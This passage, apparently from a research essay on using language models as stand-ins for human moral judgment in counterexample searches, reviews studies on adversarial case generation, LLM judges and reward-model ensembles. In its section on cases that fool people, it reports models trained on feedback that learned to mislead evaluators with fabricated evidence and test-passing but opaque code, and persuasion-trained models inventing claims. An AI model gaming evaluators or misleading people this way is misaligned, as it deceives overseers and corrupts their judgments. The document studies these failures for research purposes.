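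There is a little evidence on whether Centaur could do this for moral questions. Binz and colleagues tested it on several kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including one on moral decisions, and report that it predicted people's choices well in all of them. Nobody in these studies used it to search for counterexamples to a moral theory.

### Sentences that two models disagree about

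The searches so far mostly left the wording of cases unchanged. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) changed sentences word by word, guided by language models' scores. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing, and compared their answers with those of nine language models, all now old. The best known was GPT-2, and the simplest was a table of how often pairs of words occur together.

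The nine models predicted people's choices about equally well on sentences taken at random from Reddit. The table of word pairs was not significantly worse than GPT-2. Someone who validated the models on such a sample would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

The team then looked for controversial pairs, in which one model gives the first sentence the higher probability and another gives it to the second. At least one of the two models must be wrong about people, so the team needed human answers only after the search. On controversial pairs of ordinary Reddit sentences, six of the nine models did significantly worse than a prediction based on other people's answers, which the earlier test had not revealed.

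Next, the team made its own controversial sentences. A program replaced words in a real sentence to make it as improbable as possible according to one model without making it less probable according to another. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was much less probable according to GPT-2 but not according to a model called ELECTRA. On these sentences, the weakest models predicted people's choices worse than chance. Even GPT-2 made some large errors. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a probability about 40 billion times that of "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second.

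In the most relevant test, people chose between each rewritten sentence and the real sentence it came from. The accepting model had rated the rewritten sentence at least as highly, so if the model were right, people should have chosen it at least half the time. They chose it less than half the time for each of the nine models, even though the search required only that the accepting model's score not fall.

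A generator that edits a moral case so that the stand-in still condemns it would follow much the same procedure. The models in this experiment are far weaker than current ones, and judging whether a sentence sounds natural is not a moral judgment. The results are still instructive, because randomly chosen sentences revealed almost nothing about the models' errors, existing sentences chosen for disagreement revealed some, and sentences written to produce disagreement revealed the most.

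A philosopher with two candidate stand-ins could also use the method to find cases on which the two disagree, then put those cases to people. This would expose more errors per survey than a random sample of cases. It would miss any error that both stand-ins make, and Golan and colleagues say that finding failures common to all models needs other procedures.

### When the attack works on people too

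A search against a model of people can also find weaknesses that people really have. Dezfouli et al. (2020) trained a model of how people make choices and used it to build an automated opponent that tried to steer people towards choices its designers wanted. The opponent succeeded with people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and making social decisions.

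People responded to these finds as the model predicted, which they had not done with Golan and colleagues' sentences, but they were responding to manipulation. If a generator learned to write cases that manipulate people's moral verdicts, a survey would confirm all its counterexamples, even though none of them would be good evidence about considered judgment.

How much carries over from the model to people varies a good deal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports a similar test with images. Small changes designed to fool image-recognition models also shifted people's answers, but far less than the models'.

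### Moral cases and rules written by models

Two studies of moral text each carried out about half of a counterexample search. One generated cases and asked people about them, but did not select cases that conflicted with a principle. The other selected cases on a huge scale, but used models rather than people as judges.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 50 scenarios in eight versions each. The versions differed in whether a harm was a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. One hundred people rated 80 of the resulting items, with about twenty ratings per item, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated the same 80.

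People rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, and so did both models. These effects were small. Neither people's ratings nor the models' showed the expected difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated with each other at only .63. The models reproduced the broad pattern on generated dilemmas, but this is weak evidence about the cases with extreme scores that a long search would find. The team deliberately used mild cases and never picked any for their scores.

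The study's most useful lesson is that GPT-4, which generated the stories, could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions at once. The team therefore had it write them separately and supervised that stage. In one of the published "means" stories, an architect renovates a park, and residents can't use it for a while. The closure is arguably a side effect, since the park improves through the building work, not through keeping people out. If a philosopher were testing the principle "never harm someone as a means", the system would get the principle's verdict on this story wrong, and the search would report a false conflict even if the stand-in predicted people's verdicts perfectly.

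The larger study tested a different kind of principle, the rules in the specifications that AI developers publish to set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that bring such rules into conflict. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. Three models wrote more than 410,000 requests, each designed so that two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

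Twelve models answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the team kept requests where the ratings had a standard deviation of at least 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Disagreement therefore seems to be a good guide to problems in the specification, at least as judged by the three models.

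The judges often disagreed with each other, however. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Judges who found fault at these rates but at random would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, expresses how far the judges got from chance to perfect agreement:

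$$\kappa = \frac{0.722 - 0.520}{1 - 0.520} = 0.42$$

In one case, o3 and Claude disagreed about a response that gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. o3 found the response acceptable because nothing in it was false, while Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues read such cases themselves and attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the specification, which is useful to know for whoever has to rewrite it.

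The number of counterexamples found depends heavily on the voting rule, which is a serious problem for a philosopher counting them. The rate is 9.7% if two of the three judges must find fault with an answer, and 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Only a survey could show which rule comes closer to people's verdicts.

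## Do the model's errors add to people's own?

The gap between considered judgment, J, and the stand-in's verdict, M, is people's own error plus the model's error in predicting people's verdict, H:

$$J - M = (J - H) + (H - M)$$

The model's error and people's own error can each be positive or negative, so they can add up or cancel out. Here are three made-up acts, rated from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly permissible).

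| The model | J | H | M | People's error, J − H | Model's error, H − M | Total, J − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people's bias and enlarges it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lacks people's bias | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Has a bias of its own | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, a survey would report that the model missed by 0.2, although it gave exactly the verdict people would reach on reflection. Over many cases, the average squared errors are related by

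$$E[(J-M)^2] = E[(J-H)^2] + E[(H-M)^2] + 2E[(J-H)(H-M)]$$

If the two errors are unrelated, the last term is zero and the model increases the total error. If the model enlarges people's biases, the last term is positive and increases the total further. If the model tends to lack people's biases, the last term is negative and can outweigh the term before it. With typical errors of 0.2 in each layer, the typical total error is 0.4 if the errors always point the same way, 0.28 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they always cancel.

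The Moral Machine comparison by bin Ahmad and Takemoto has possible examples of all three. Most GPT-4o models favoured law-abiding pedestrians about twice as strongly as people did (0.8 against 0.4). They favoured the young over the old less than people did (0.2 against 0.5), and they strongly preferred pedestrians over passengers (above 0.5), while people had almost no preference (0.1). But calling any of these differences a bias requires a moral view. For example, someone who thinks a car should ignore age will say the models' weaker preference for the young partly corrects people's bias, while someone who thinks the young have more to lose will call it a new mistake. The preference for certain answer labels that Oh and Demberg found is a clearer case of a model's own bias, since nobody thinks an option's label affects whether it is right.

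A stand-in that correlates highly with people may therefore not predict considered judgments (J) well. Suppose J has a variance of 1 and people's verdicts add an independent error with a variance of 0.25. Stand-in A copies people's verdicts, including their errors, and adds a further error with a variance of 0.1. Stand-in B has none of people's errors but has its own independent error with a variance of 0.2.

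| | Correlation with people | Correlation with considered judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | .89 |
| Stand-in A | .96 | .86 |
| Stand-in B | .82 | .91 |

B is a better judge than A, and slightly better than people, but a survey would favour A.

Even a stand-in like B adds new errors that a search can exploit, because a few large ones can fill the top of the list even if B's average error is smaller than people's.

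### How far are people from considered judgment?

Nobody can observe J, but we can calculate a minimum for people's error. If two presentations of a case differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, J is the same for both. So if people's average ratings of the two differ by one point, at least one average is half a point or more away from J.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders, and the order affected all three groups by similar amounts. They were testing the "expertise defence", the idea that philosophers are less prone to such errors than other people. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this defence as a reply to early experiments that had tested almost only laypeople.

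Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from the effect. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

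| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

These averages combine both groups, and the philosophers' ratings depended on order at least as much as the non-philosophers' did. The average rating of Switch went from mildly good to very slightly bad when it followed one of the other cases. People's error in one of the two orders would be at least half a point even if Push teaches them something relevant about Switch, such as that it also involves killing someone. The better verdict would then be 4.2, and 3.2 would be the mistaken one.

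Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, an unusual disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between a safe programme that would save 200 of them and a risky one with a one in four chance of saving everyone. A similar scenario involved a nuclear meltdown. In the first of these scenarios they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when the options stated how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Some researchers argue that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, so the effect should then be smaller among experts, and it wasn't.

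Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the boxcar cases and were less likely to give both the same rating (39% did, against 54% of the rest). But the effects of order and wording were no smaller in this group. They were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42% and 52%, although the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

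The experiment shows that surveying philosophers instead of the public wouldn't remove the errors in people's own verdicts. Fifteen seconds is very little time for reflection, though, so verdicts might be more stable after months of argument.

The evidence that order also changes people's principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Among those who saw Push first, 46% did. The 2015 study found no such difference (59% and 62%).

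*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when the preceding case describes an act they condemn. The small shifts for Push and Drop suggest that this rule is slightly too strict, but Switch fits it well. The effect matters when a philosopher shows people a search's best finds one after another. People may condemn most of these acts, and seeing them could lower the ratings of harmless acts that the stand-in had misjudged. The survey would then confirm some false counterexamples that people would have rejected if they had seen them alone.

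A model asked about each case in a fresh conversation can't show this kind of order effect. This is a small advantage, because a survey can also avoid the effect by showing each person only one case. People's other biases are harder to keep out of models, whose verdicts favour inaction more strongly than people's do.

### Do models already judge better than people?

If models were closer to considered judgment than people are, a philosopher would have a reason to trust them even when they disagree with a survey. The best evidence that models are closer comes from experiments in which people rated moral answers without knowing who or what had written them.

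Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, collected human and GPT-4 explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Students in an introductory philosophy course wrote the human explanations, and the team selected the best from 68 respondents. GPT-4 wrote its explanations under a length limit. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs and rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

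*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger rival than students, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the team's preprint as concluding that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", but also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results.

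A defender of the model could argue that people often recognise a good moral argument they wouldn't have come up with. If so, their preference for the model's advice is evidence about what they would conclude after more thought.

One problem is that people were rating prose, while a counterexample search uses only the verdict. In one example from Aharoni and colleagues, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both give the verdict that this is wrong, but GPT-4's answer is more elegantly written and refers to the victim's "safety and personal autonomy". A preference for that answer doesn't show which of them is the better judge of whether robbery is wrong. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the ratings to style.

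In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and two old GPT-3.5 models, then asked other people whether they agreed with the verdicts and justifications. People agreed more with the models than with other people on "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but more with other people on questions with no moral stakes. To change the style, the team then had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typing errors. With these versions, people showed no overall preference for either source.

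The evidence that style was responsible is weaker than it looks, because the team rewrote answers from the older model, text-davinci-002, whose advantage on personal dilemmas wasn't statistically significant. Length and typing errors also didn't predict whether people agreed with an answer. The newer model, text-davinci-003, had a clear advantage, but it endorsed the harmful act in personal dilemmas less often than people did. Since most people reject those acts, it may have gained agreement simply by giving the popular answer more often than respondents did.

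People also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, even when they were wrong about the source. So ratings can depend on where people think an answer came from as well as on what it says.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and some laypeople to pick out the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Hundreds of people then compared the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from published research, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of these tasks, and four did better at picking out relevant features.

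The team suspected that such stories make the task easier for the model, because they mention little except the relevant features. So it prepared twelve new stories from ordinary narratives, removing morally loaded language and leaving the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than laypeople at finding those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the lay answer on this task fell from about 53% to 41%. The models did about as well as laypeople at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a clear conclusion.

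Kilov and colleagues didn't control for style either, and GPT-4o, one of the models that held up, had helped rewrite the stories. All six models are also old. Philosophers' counterexamples are much more like the published stories, because philosophers deliberately remove irrelevant details. The reversal is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants advice about their own life than for someone who wants a verdict on Transplant. A generator that buries the decisive fact in a long story could still exploit the weakness.

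In the same experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than laypeople's. That could mean philosophers have no special skill at this, or that ordinary raters don't recognise it. The comparison with Appiah has the same ambiguity. These studies all use people's ratings to decide which moral answer is better, so they measure H for a different question. If people share a bias, they will probably prefer answers that reflect it, and a model that had corrected the bias would score lower.

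### Which verdict should the model predict?

Whether the model's departures from people's verdicts are errors depends on what the philosopher wants to use as evidence. If the evidence is popular opinion, as in the versions of reflective equilibrium that use surveys, every gap between H and M is an error, even where the model's verdict is wiser than the public's.

If the evidence is considered judgment, some of the gaps between the model's verdicts and people's may correct people's errors. Kilov and colleagues compare predicting moral verdicts to predicting answers in mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and we wouldn't call it good at mathematics. Mathematicians can prove which answers are mistakes, but when a model permits an act that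 people condemn, no comparable proof shows whether it has avoided a prejudice or failed to account for something people noticed.

Experts can't simply supply the answer key. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's responses to cases, such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would approximate the advice of whoever had trained it. Replacing the public's verdicts with ethicists' changes whose opinion counts as H but still leaves J unmeasured.

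Consistency is a partial test of whether a judge is right. A model that reverses its verdict when someone renames the options must be wrong at least once, whatever J is, and so must a person who chooses differently when "will die" replaces "will be saved". Passing the test is only weak evidence that a judge is right, because a model that always gave the same prejudiced answer would also pass.

For most searches, H is therefore the safer target. A survey can detect when M departs from H, and the philosopher can then argue openly about whether people's verdict deserves trust. If the model predicts J directly, a single number combines its estimate of what people would think on reflection with its errors about what they think now, and nobody can separate the two. A model's disagreement with people can still be a useful prompt to look for an argument. A good argument should persuade people without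 any appeal to the model's authority.

### When a case fools people as well as the model

A search tuned to the model may also find cases that mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), using tasks with known answers. They distinguish three rewards that closely match the three verdicts: whether the answer is correct (J), whether a person accepts it (H), and an automatic substitute for the person (M). They trained models on the substitute and then showed people the models' answers.

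In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
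|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. In the reading task, the models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes. Models trained on real correctness misled people far less often.

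The programming result is especially relevant to a stand-in because optimisation produced programs that fooled people even though the substitute reward was, by the usual standard, close to as good as it could be. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at .59, nearly as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (.63).

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, having found serious flaws in the code. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't check an answer. The model being trained saw too little of the passage to work out the answer to about 86% to 88% of questions, so it could usually learn only to sound right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

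Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the signs of exploitation disappeared. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they mainly object that Wen and colleagues' numbers are little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

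The flawed version may be more informative about a counterexample search. The repaired reward model could compare an answer with the passage, so correct answers tended to score well. A moral stand-in has no comparable source to check for people's considered judgments. When real counterexamples are scarce, the generator is closer to the model that couldn't see the passage and could only try to persuade.

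Later work has found the same tendency in other settings, although mostly without testing whether people are fooled. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and misleading language increased too. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, one model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. It had not been told to lie, but inventing claims was an effective way to improve its score.

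A moral generator wouldn't need to invent facts, since everything in its stories is already made up. It could use the effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured. Suppose the principle is "maximise lives saved", and the generator learns to open its story with someone pushing a hiker in front of a boxcar before presenting the case of a person who flips a switch. If the opening works as a separate case did in the experiment, people's average verdict on the switch case will move from mildly good to very slightly bad. The stand-in may well predict this correctly. The search would then report a counterexample, and a survey using the same text would confirm it, although people shown only the switch case would approve.

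Some tricks that work on a model don't work on people. Dezfouli's automated opponent worked on people, but Golan and colleagues' rewritten sentences mostly didn't. A trick should usually fail with people if it relies on a quirk of the model, such as a bias toward a particular label, and is more likely to work on both if it relies on something the model learned from people.

A human check removes only the cases that fool the model alone. Suppose a search returns 100 cases, of which 30 are real counterexamples, 50 fool only the model, and 20 fool both the model and people. Survey respondents will confirm 50 cases, but they would change their minds about 20 of those (40%) after reflection. If a better stand-in cuts the number that fool only the model from 50 to 10, respondents will confirm 50 cases out of 60. The share confirmed rises from 50% to 83%, but 40% of the confirmed cases will still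 be ones that fool people.

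## What makes a language-model judge harder to exploit?

A philosopher can use several remedies to keep a search for counterexamples from exploiting the model. They all target differences between the model's verdicts and people's, so they can all miss a case that misleads people too.

### Letting people decide

The simplest remedy is to use the stand-in only to choose which cases people see. In the running example, the principle conflicts with people's verdicts on 2% of 10,000 cases and the stand-in is 95% accurate. People would check the 680 flagged cases and confirm 190 conflicts, or about 3.6 checks per real conflict, compared with 50 if the philosopher drew cases at random. If fifty raters each spent half a minute on every case they checked, finding one real conflict would take an hour and a half of total reading time instead of 21 hours.

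As the principle improves, the filter saves a larger share of the checking, but people still have to check more cases to find each real conflict. Once repairs have cut the conflicts to 0.2% of cases, people have to check 27 flagged cases to find one, compared with 500 if the cases are picked at random.

When people make the final decision, a false alarm wastes only reading time, but a missed case is worse because nobody notices it. If the stand-in's errors were random, it would miss only 10 of the 200 real conflicts. But suppose 60 of the 200 involve someone who does a good deed out of spite, and the stand-in, which rarely infers spite, approves of all 60, just as the principle does. The filter would then return about 133 real conflicts. The survey would confirm those, but its results wouldn't show that a whole kind of counterexample was missing.

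Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on ordinary test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using some models to grade others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. If the judge grades a moral principle instead of a model, it will overrate a bad principle that shares its mistakes and underrate a very good one.

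The only way to find counterexamples the stand-in missed is to have people read some of the cases it didn't flag. In the example with spite, about 0.7% of the unflagged cases are real conflicts, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two on average and have an 88% chance of containing at least one. Reading them would take 125 hours. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean over 90 missed counterexamples.

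### Correcting a rate with a small survey

Some questions are about many cases at once, such as how strongly people object, on average, to the cases a search has found. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, answer such questions by combining a small survey with a model's predictions for a much larger set. Their estimate of an average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

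The first term is the model's average over N cases that nobody has surveyed. The second is the amount by which the model overshot people's answers, Y, on the n surveyed cases. Subtracting it removes the model's bias, however large, because both terms contain the same bias on average. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of the model's errors and of its predictions.

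Suppose a search keeps 2,100 cases, and the philosopher surveys people on a random 100 of them. The stand-in gives the other 2,000 an average conflict score of 0.70. On the surveyed cases, its average is 0.71 and people's is 0.40, so it overshoots by 0.31. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.31, or 0.39. With standard deviations of 0.20 for people's scores, 0.12 for the stand-in's and 0.16 for the difference between them, the margin of error is 0.03. The survey alone would give a margin of 0.04 and would need about 150 cases to match the combined method.

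On six real problems, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer human or expert labels to reach a conclusion. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, they needed 189 labelled images instead of 449. When they treated the predictions as real data, the confidence interval missed the true value every time. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to simulated survey answers.

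The method can do worse than a plain survey when counterexamples are rare. Suppose the philosopher wants to know how often the principle conflicts with people's verdicts, which is 2% of the time in the running example. The stand-in reports 6.8%, and the correction brings this down to 2% on average. But the stand-in's mistakes are more common than the conflicts, so the correction itself is noisy, and the interval is about 1.6 times as wide as with people's answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and solves it by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

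$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - \lambda f(X_i)\big)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. The best weight here is about 0.28, which reduces the number of cases to survey by only about a quarter compared with using people alone, even though the model is 95% accurate.

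Correcting an average doesn't show that any particular case is a counterexample. An average of 0.39 could mean that people mildly object to every case, or strongly object to half and accept the rest. Subtracting 0.31 from a case's score of 0.90 gives 0.59, but if the errors vary as much as in the example, people's score for that case could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.90. To use the case against a principle, the philosopher still has to ask people about it.

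The surveyed cases must also be ones the search selected. If the philosopher had surveyed 100 cases at random from everything the generator wrote, the stand-in might have overshot by only 0.01, because its errors mostly cancel out across the full set. The estimate would then have been 0.69 instead of 0.39, with a narrow margin of error that made it look trustworthy.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for some differences between the surveyed cases and the cases the search keeps by reweighting the survey. This works if the weights are known and people would judge a given case the same way in either set. But when the search keeps only cases above a threshold, every surveyed case below it gets a weight of zero. If the search keeps a tenth of what the generator writes, only about ten of the 100 surveyed cases count. Reweighting fails completely if training has taught the generator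 to write kinds of cases it never wrote before, because the earlier survey contains nothing like them.

### Are several judges better than one?

If different models make different mistakes, a case that fools one judge should fail to fool another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with a panel of five reward models. The models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. The team combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

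In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 replies, the gold score never fell when the team used the lowest score or the penalty for disagreement. It did fall with the plain average when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken judge can still pull up an average. The panels' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The equivalent for counterexamples would be to score each case by the least conflict that any judge finds:

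$$\text{score}(x) = \min_i \left| P(x) - M_i(x) \right|$$

The drawback is that one mistaken judge is then enough to reject a real counterexample.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models built on different language models picked different winners from the same sixteen replies more than half the time. In one summarisation test, judged by a larger reward model, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a panel built on one language model and 90% for a panel built on five.

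Reinforcement learning still exploited weaknesses that every judge shared. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data contained lists, but after training against a panel, about half of the system's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the panel scored quality, and became shorter and less specific when it scored factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that panels reveal uncertainty well for borderline cases but poorly for outputs far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake.

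Later work has mostly reduced the computing that panels need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate outputs, which worked about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save computing, such as averaging the weights of several reward models. But judges that share most of their parts are unlikely to have the variety that helped Eisenstein and colleagues' panels.

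How much a panel helps depends heavily on how many errors its members share. Suppose three judges are each 95% accurate, and the search flags a case only if all three disagree with the principle.

| Judges | Real conflicts flagged | Mistakes flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Three, with independent errors | 171 | 1 | 99% |
| Three, with error correlation of .56 | 182 | 280 | 39% |

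The last row assumes that the correlation comes from cases that fool all three judges at once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two replies was better. All three were between 91% and 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

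Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three frontier models are worth only 1.4 judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, has a correlation of .21 and is worth 3.5. Changing the prompt style made no difference to the correlation on that dataset, so asking one model in two ways is not a way to get an independent second opinion.

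Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either, because frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they have different makers and designs. In one set of test questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

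Weaker models might still be useful on a panel, because their errors correlated with those of frontier models at only .07. Adding five of them to six frontier models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. Compared with the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

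The closest evidence on moral cases comes from the reworded scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, with the mosquito and the elevator. The four models' ratings correlated with each other at between .71 and .92, but with people's at only .46 to .64. These figures are enough to calculate how well the average of the four would have predicted people. If r_i is each model's correlation with people and r_ij is the correlation between two models (1 for a model with itself), then after putting all the ratings on a common scale,

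$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}}} = \frac{2.24}{\sqrt{13.86}} = .60$$

The best single model, Llama, did better than that, at .64. If the models had resembled each other only as much as each resembled people, their average would have reached about .80. The four models are old and two of them are versions of Llama, so a newer, more varied panel might do better. But agreement among these four about the mosquito would have given a philosopher little reason for confidence in their verdict.

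### Limiting the search

A less thorough search has fewer chances to find the judge's mistakes. The philosopher can stop early, or add a penalty for moving away from the generator's usual output, as developers do when they train chatbots. The generator then maximises

$$E[\text{score}] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

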